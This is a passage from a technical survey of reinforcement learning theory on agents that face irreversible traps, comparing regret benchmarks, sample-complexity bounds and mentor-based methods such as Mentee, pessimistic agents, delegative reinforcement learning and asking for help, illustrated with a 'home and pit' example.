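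The requirement to return to the first state can also be too strict. At the two doors, no policy can go back, so the agent has no rivals. The same happens to an agent that starts in A in the weakly communicating sketch, although leaving A does no harm. One could instead require rivals to keep the gain they started with. They could then go from A to C, but applying this rule would require knowing the gain available after the move.

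### Grading the policy from every state

The remaining repair ignores the rewards that the agent collected while learning and grades the policy it recommends at the end. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, call a policy π ε-optimal if

g*(s) − g_π(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

In the home and pit example, a policy that jumps from H has a shortfall of 0.6 in H, wherever the learner is. A policy that works in H has no shortfall in either state. So the learner can no longer improve its grade by moving to a state where less is possible.

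The algorithm learns such a policy using a simulator. It can sample a next state for any state and action any number of times, so it can find out where the jump leads without getting stuck there. Zurek and Chen use the simulator because they say low regret is "trivially impossible" for an agent that has to act in a general MDP.

Their algorithm is given the rewards from the start. It draws the same number of samples for every action in every state and uses them to build an estimated MDP. It then adds tiny random amounts to the rewards and finds the best policy for a discount factor close to 1.

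The number of samples it needs depends on the transient-time parameter B, which Zurek and Chen introduce. B is an upper limit on the expected time an agent following a fixed policy spends in states it will eventually leave for good, over all deterministic stationary policies and starting states. In the home and pit example with a plain jump, B is 1, because an agent that jumps spends one step at home. If the home also offers the dangerous job with a 1% risk, B is 100.

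An example with three states shows why B matters. In the starting state, the first action pays 1 per step but has a small probability, say 0.001, of leading to a state that pays 0 forever. The second action leads to a state that pays 0.5 forever and is better in the long run. An algorithm needs about 1,000 samples of the first action to see even one transition to the state that pays 0. Even a discounted planner that knew all the probabilities would choose the first action unless γ were above about 0.999. B is 1,000 in this example, but the span of the optimal bias is 0, so the span can't account for the difficulty.

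For S states and K actions, the total number of samples is at most of order

S·K·(B + span)/ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors, and Zurek and Chen prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Their theory takes the span to be at least 1. With ε = 0.1, the expression gives 800 for the home and the pit and about 61,000 once we add the dangerous job. The planner also has to look further ahead. With the discount factor that they prescribe, its average horizon rises from 240 steps to about 12,000.

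*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) extends the use of B to agents that must satisfy constraints and proves that the number of samples they need again grows in proportion to B.

The algorithm needs upper limits on B and the span as inputs. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) shows that a similar method needs no such inputs if the diameter is finite or if, under every policy, the starting state soon has little effect on where the agent is, but neither condition allows traps.

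Lee and Ryu's method for multichain MDPs uses a simulator to improve a policy directly, without building an estimated MDP. It considers only policies that give every action at least some small probability, and guarantees a result close to the best of these. The restriction avoids sudden changes in gain. At home, for example, lowering the probability of working from 1 to 0.999999 lowers the gain from 0.6 to 0, because the agent eventually jumps. Every policy in the restricted set also eventually jumps, so the method's benchmark in the home and the pit is 0. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) points out this weaker notion of optimality and notes that the number of samples grows like 1/ε^6, compared with 1/ε² for its own method, which doesn't allow traps.

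Without a simulator, a good grade may not indicate how the agent itself fares. A lone agent could end up in the pit with a perfect policy for the home, as with Yu and Heidt's algorithm. The grade is useful if someone can give the policy to another agent that is still at home.

Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) define separate scores for the two purposes in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*. Deployed policy evaluation measures how well the recommended policy would do from the usual starting states, and adds up its shortfalls over training. Continuing policy evaluation is the average reward the agent collects during its lifetime. The deployed score matters for a robot that practises closing a door so that it can do so later in someone's house, while the continuing score matters for one that learns while keeping a house clean. Sharma and colleagues say that an algorithm can typically optimize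 only one of the two.

They also point out that most experiments hide the damage from mistakes by resetting the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps. A person who stepped in every few hours or days would provide a reset only every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. A plain jump would lose about 600 units of reward if resets came once in 1,000 steps on average, and about 600,000 if they came once in a million. For environments with irreversible states, Sharma and colleagues let the agent ask for an intervention.

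## Repairs that compare the agent with a mentor

An agent at the two doors can't tell which one is good, but somebody else may know. Several researchers therefore let the agent hand a decision to a mentor, a person or trusted program that chooses the action for it. The agent watches what the mentor does and what happens next, so it can learn about its surroundings without testing every danger itself. Researchers can also measure the agent against the mentor instead of against an optimal policy that nobody knows.

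This benchmark, too, can be computed from the first state, as the reward the mentor would have collected from there, or from the agent's current state, as the reward the mentor could collect by taking over.

To compare the two, suppose the home offers the plain jump and two jobs, which pay 0.6 and 0.5 per step on average. The good mentor always does the better job. The poor mentor does the better job on one step in ten and the worse job otherwise. The careless mentor does the better job but takes the plain jump on 1% of steps. For an agent that jumps at step 1 of 1,000, the benchmarks give these results:

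| Mentor | Mentor's expected reward | Agent's regret, mentor starting at home | Agent's shortfall after the jump, mentor taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Poor | 510 | 510 | 0 |
| Careless | 59 | 59 | 0 |

If the mentor takes over from the agent's position, the agent has no shortfall after the jump, because no mentor can earn anything in the pit. If the mentor starts at home, the jump shows up in the regret only when the mentor is careful. The careless mentor lasts about 100 steps and earns less than 60 however long the run, so regret per step against it goes to zero even for an agent that jumps immediately.

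### Mentee

After proving that asymptotically optimal agents try everything, Cohen and colleagues proposed a Bayesian agent called Mentee. It has beliefs about which computable environment it is in and which policy its mentor follows. When it acts for itself, it maximises its expected discounted reward. To explore, it defers to the mentor.

The decision to defer depends on how much Mentee expects to learn. Let I(m, k) be the information that, k steps ago, it expected to gain by letting the mentor act for m steps. This information measures how far its beliefs about the environment and the mentor would shift. The probability of deferring is

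the sum, over m = 1, 2, 3, … and over k from 0 to m − 1, of (1/(m²(m + 1))) · min(1, η·I(m, k)/m),

where η is an exploration constant. The weights add up to 1, so the result is a probability. The older estimates give Mentee some chance of leaving the mentor in charge for a whole stretch of m steps.

Suppose that η is 1 and Mentee already knows its environment, but thinks the mentor is equally likely to always do the better job or always do the worse one. One deferral would show which, so the expected information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for every m. Mentee defers with probability 39% at its first step. If it defers, it has nothing more to learn, and the probability drops to 4% at the next step and 1% at the one after.

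Cohen and colleagues prove two limit theorems, for agents whose effective horizon stays bounded, as it does with a fixed γ. With probability 1, the chance of deferring goes to zero, and

the lower limit of V_Mentee(h) − V_mentor(h) is at least 0.

The proof relies on Mentee's initial uncertainty being finite. If the chance of deferring kept returning to some fixed level, Mentee would gain infinite information over its lifetime, which is impossible. As Mentee has less left to learn, its predictions about both the mentor's policy and its own become accurate. Because it chooses the policy with the highest predicted value, it can't keep falling short of the mentor.

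In the second theorem, h is the history Mentee itself has produced. Once Mentee is in the pit, both values are 0, so the theorem holds. An agent that jumped at step 1 and never asked for help would also satisfy both theorems in this environment. The protection comes from letting a careful mentor explore.

Mentee can still fall into the pit when it acts for itself. Suppose it thinks the jump leads to the palace with probability 0.7 and to the pit otherwise. Jumping then has an expected value of 0.7 per step and working 0.6, so Mentee jumps the first time it doesn't defer to the mentor. If it gave the pit a probability of 99%, it would stay at home. Watching the good mentor doesn't teach it that the jump is dangerous, because it updates its beliefs about the mentor separately from those about the environment. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of the agent's safety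 on the whole", since poor generalisation could lead Mentee to destruction while it is exploiting what it knows.

They tested Mentee in the 10-by-10 grid experiment in which Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all fell into traps. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the other three agents or its mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps.

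In this experiment, Mentee was also unlikely to take risks on its own. Its prior gave every cell a 25% chance each of being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap, so a cell it knew nothing about had an expected reward of roughly −7 per step. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about environments where an untried action looks attractive but turns out to be a trap.

The experiment shows that Mentee can improve on a poor mentor. A mentor who wanders at random sometimes passes a dispenser, and Mentee can then go back to it. A careless mentor is a greater problem. If Mentee deferred on 67 of 1,000 steps and the mentor jumped into the pit on 1% of those steps, Mentee would end up there in 49% of runs, even if it never jumped by itself. Cohen and colleagues therefore want a mentor whom people trust not to cause the harm they fear, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery.

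An alternative is to let the mentor watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues say this would be better if the mentor could recognise danger as it arose, but they doubt that mentors can do this in complex environments. A mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is too complicated or unfamiliar to occur to them, and they might fail to recognise it in someone else's plan.

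### Pessimism and precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses the risk in Mentee's own decisions. Its agent lists possible environments, starting with the most probable, until the total probability it assigns them exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the listed environments.

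With β = 0.95 and a 70% probability of the palace, the list includes both the palace and the pit. The worst case for jumping is the pit, so the agent works. If the palace had a probability of 99%, it alone would cover enough of the agent's beliefs, and the agent would jump. To keep it at home, its designers would have to set β to 0.99 or more. (The theory requires every actual reward to be above some positive number, so the pit has to pay a little, say 0.01.)

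Pessimism discourages exploration, so this agent also has a mentor. At each step, it samples an environment and a mentor policy from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if the sampled policy's value in that environment exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value approaches at least the mentor's and that the chance of deferring goes to zero. Both results also use the agent's own history, so they have the same gap as Mentee's. A separate safety theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime. For any event in a chosen complexity class, a suitable set of possible environments and a high enough β ensure, with probability as close to 1 as the designers like, that the event either never happens or is first caused by the mentor.

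The theorem covers the event "the agent enters the pit" if it is simple enough, even if the designers never described it and nobody thought of it. But the theorem restricts good novelties as much as bad ones, and entering the palace is also unprecedented. Once the careless mentor has jumped, the theorem no longer helps, and it explicitly allows that outcome.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) similarly pairs a performance guarantee with a safety guarantee. The agent uses the uncertainty in a universal Bayesian prior to identify when optimising is risky, then returns control to a trusted mentor. The paper proves that the agent has sublinear regret relative to its best mentor, and that its optimising policy doesn't trigger any given low-complexity event until a mentor does. A single careless mentor could therefore remove the protection against the pit. The paper leaves computable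 approximations and ways to prevent unsafe successor agents to future work.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy fixes the benchmark at the first state and uses the optimal policy, not the mentor's. Regret is

(1 − γ) · (V*(s_1) − the agent's expected discounted reward from s_1).

One reason for this choice is that some episodic regret measures treat earlier episodes as "given", so a trap no longer counts as a fatal mistake. Under Kosoy's definition, an agent that takes the plain jump at step 11 has a regret of 0.54 at γ = 0.99, and this approaches 0.6 as γ approaches 1.

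A learner succeeds if its regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1. As γ rises, the learning phase takes up a shrinking share of the agent's horizon, so ordinary early mistakes stop mattering, but a fall into the pit still counts in full.

The mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor, must be "ε-sane" in every state:

- The advisor takes only actions that preserve the gain, so never enters a trap.
- With probability above ε, the advisor takes an action that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1.

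The post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* describes weakening an earlier requirement that the optimal action be the advisor's most likely choice.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each specifying an environment and how the advisor behaves in it. At the start of each time interval, it chooses a hypothesis by Thompson sampling. It removes any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. The agent takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

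Because each hypothesis links the advisor's behavior to the environment, the agent can learn where an action leads by seeing that the advisor avoids it. Suppose the agent has two buttons at home and doesn't know which means "work" and which means "jump". Under each hypothesis, a sane advisor never presses the button for the jump. The agent delegates once, sees which button the advisor presses, and discards the hypothesis that this button means "jump".

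The advisor also resolves the choice between the pit and the palace, for which no unaided algorithm could guarantee a regret below 0.24·T. A sane advisor jumps with probability above ε if the jump leads to the palace, and never jumps if it leads to the pit. Suppose the agent starts with equal probabilities for the two, with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01. If the advisor keeps working through 44 delegations, the agent can drop the palace hypothesis, because there would be at most about a 1% chance of seeing no jump in that many delegations if the palace were real.

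In general, each delegation provides information of at least order η·ε. With N hypotheses, the agent starts with ln N nats of uncertainty, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(η·ε). Lowering η makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis, but it then has to delegate more often. Kosoy lets η shrink like (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the intervals lengthen at the same rate. Regret is then at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is typically of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring other factors, at γ = 1 − 10⁻⁸, where the average horizon is 100 million steps, the regret is 0.01 and the agent delegates about 100 times.

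The agent learns to earn 0.6 per step with the good mentor, and also with the poor mentor if ε is below 0.1, because the poor mentor does the better job often enough. If the poor mentor never did the better job, the second condition would fail and the theorem would not apply. The theorem also does not apply to the careless mentor, who fails the first condition no matter how rarely the jump occurs.

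### A catastrophe already under way

The requirement never to lower the gain becomes very strict when the agent starts in danger. Suppose the agent has a small probability δ of falling into the pit at each step until somebody builds a fence. Every wasted step then lowers the expected gain, so a sane advisor would have to know the best way to build the fence and start at once, and an advisor that capable would hardly need the agent.

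An extension of delegative reinforcement learning relaxes the requirement. It divides states into safe ones, dangerous ones and corrupt ones, where the catastrophe has happened. The advisor must be fully sane in safe states, but in dangerous states may lose some long-run value, at a rate set by δ. If the best policy takes an average of τ steps to end the danger, and both τ and the average time between catastrophes are much shorter than the horizon, regret is at most of order

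δ · τ^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(−3/4).

In one example, the agent can succeed where the advisor would fail. Each complete plan is a sequence of n yes-or-no choices. Only one plan ends the danger, and carrying out any other complete plan causes the catastrophe. The advisor can usually tell a good complete plan from a bad one, but it searches for plans at random, which takes on the order of 2^n steps. The agent has a short list of candidate plans, so it can assemble one and ask the advisor to judge it.

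For n = 30, a random search takes about a billion steps. If δ is 1/n⁵, or about 1 in 24 million, the advisor working alone will almost certainly suffer the catastrophe first, while the right plan takes about 30 steps to assemble. With γ = 1 − 1/n⁶, the bound on the agent's own probability of catastrophe is of order n^(−1/4), which goes to zero slowly. Even ignoring constant factors, it is 0.43 at n = 30 and reaches 0.1 only at n = 10,000. The result also depends on the agent having the right plan on its short list.

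### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Kosoy's agent needs a finite set of states and a finite list of hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues drop both requirements in the 2026 *Journal of Machine Learning Research* version of their paper. Their agent works in multichain MDPs with infinitely many states and no resets, and it never observes rewards. When it asks, the mentor shows what they would do in the current state.

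The benchmark is the mentor's expected reward from the same starting state. The agent and the mentor each run separately for T steps, so they may end up in different states. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, because the rewards start at step 2. An agent that falls into a trap therefore fails this criterion, unless the mentor would have fallen into one too.

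The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- Similar states call for similar actions. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a state s′ when it is really in s, the probabilities of the next state differ from those under the mentor's true choice by at most L times the distance between s and s′.
- The agent can measure how far it is from states where it asked before.
- The mentor acts according to a fixed rule from a known class of policies, and the class is simple enough to learn by prediction. For some classes, this also requires that the next state is never too predictable.

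Plaut and colleagues illustrate the first assumption with X-rays, where spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably indicate similar cancer risks. The third assumption excludes hopeless cases. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) had shown in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in general any algorithm either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

The algorithm has a predictor that guesses the mentor's action. Before following a guess, the agent looks for an earlier state, within distance ε of the current one, where it asked the mentor and the mentor took that same action. If it finds one, it follows the guess. Otherwise it asks and does what the mentor does. It also asks at random on a small share of steps to train the predictor.

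The proof proceeds by three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one:

1. Standard algorithms can predict the mentor's actions with few errors if they see the right answer every time. If the agent sees it on only k of T steps on average, the bound on errors becomes T/k times the bound for a run of k steps.
2. The familiarity check limits the damage from each error. The agent follows a wrong guess only if the mentor took that action in a state within ε, so the error shifts the next state's probabilities by at most L·ε. The total damage is at most L·ε times the number of errors.
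3. Regret in an MDP is at most the number of errors, which bounds its action-based part, plus T times the total damage, which bounds its state-based part.

The last reduction shows why the total damage has to go to zero as the planned run gets longer, and why a small average damage per step wouldn't be enough. If the agent had a fixed 5% chance of falling into the pit early in the run, its expected regret against the good mentor would be about 0.03·T.

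The reduction, which turns a guarantee about avoiding catastrophe into one about reward, also relies on the agent never seeing rewards. The agent's behaviour therefore can't depend on how an evaluator defines damage, so the bound holds for every admissible definition at once, including those that define damage as the probability of entering a particular set of states.

For states described by n numbers, Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 1 and T = 1,000,000 steps, ε is 0.001 and k is about 32,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the predictor makes about 32 errors, the total damage is 0.032, and regret is about 32,000, or 0.032 per step.

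Both regret and the number of questions grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is barely slower than T when n is large. By the same rough calculation, the agent asks on 3% of a million steps for n = 1, on 53% for n = 10 and on 93% for n = 100. For n = 10, the share would take 10²² steps to fall to 10%. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They attribute the slow rate to the number of questions needed to cover the space of states, and suggest that initial data could reduce that number. The agent also has to measure distances perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which is a major open problem.

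In the example of the home and the pit, the agent asks at the first step, and the good mentor works. From then on, the agent can work without asking when the predictor suggests it. But if the predictor suggests the jump, the agent finds no earlier state where the mentor jumped, so it asks again and never jumps. To fit the poor and careless mentors into this theory, we have to suppose their choices depend on something visible in the state. If the careless mentor jumps whenever there is fog, and fog comes on 1% of steps, the agent learns to jump in fog and ends up in the pit with almost no regret.

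### Does the mentor limit what the agent can achieve?

An agent that only copies its mentor can't do much better than the mentor. How far this objection applies depends on the theorem. For the home with two jobs, the table gives the lowest long-run average reward that is compatible with each performance guarantee:

| Mentor | Cohen and colleagues | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
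| Good | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Poor | 0 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Careless | 0 | No guarantee | 0 |

Mentee's figure is 0 throughout because the theorem also holds in the pit. If Mentee stays at home, the theorem guarantees that it will at least match the mentor. It may do better, as it did on the grid, but nothing ensures this, because Mentee may never try the other job if it believes that job is worse.

Kosoy's theorem ensures that the agent does better than a mediocre mentor. Suppose the home had ten jobs, one paying 0.6 and nine paying 0.5, and the advisor picked among them at random. The advisor would be sane for any ε below 0.1 and would earn an average of 0.51 per step. An agent that always delegated would also earn 0.51, and its regret of 0.09 per step would never shrink. The agent reaches 0.6 by noticing which job pays best and doing it every time. It relies on the advisor to show which actions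 are safe and works out for itself which of those are good.

Plaut and colleagues' agent has no such way to improve. Without rewards, it can't tell the better job from the worse one, so it copies the poor mentor and earns about 0.51. Their definition of regret allows for a suboptimal mentor, but low regret then means only that the agent is about as good as that mentor.

Other kinds of help don't require the helper to know what is best. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, the agent specifies a policy and requests a rollout, a record of what happens when someone or something follows that policy. For a large class of multichain MDPs, the paper's algorithm has an "active regret" (the paper's term) of order √T and requests only about ln T transitions. With rollouts from a simulator, the agent could discover a palace that no mentor had ever visited.

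If no help is available, the agent needs an action it already knows is safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) lets the agent abstain instead of asking a mentor, since a capable mentor can be expensive or impractical at scale. The agent abstains when a situation looks unfamiliar, and its expected regret is sublinear when the situations it meets are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. That condition fails in the home and the pit, where a jump changes every situation that follows.
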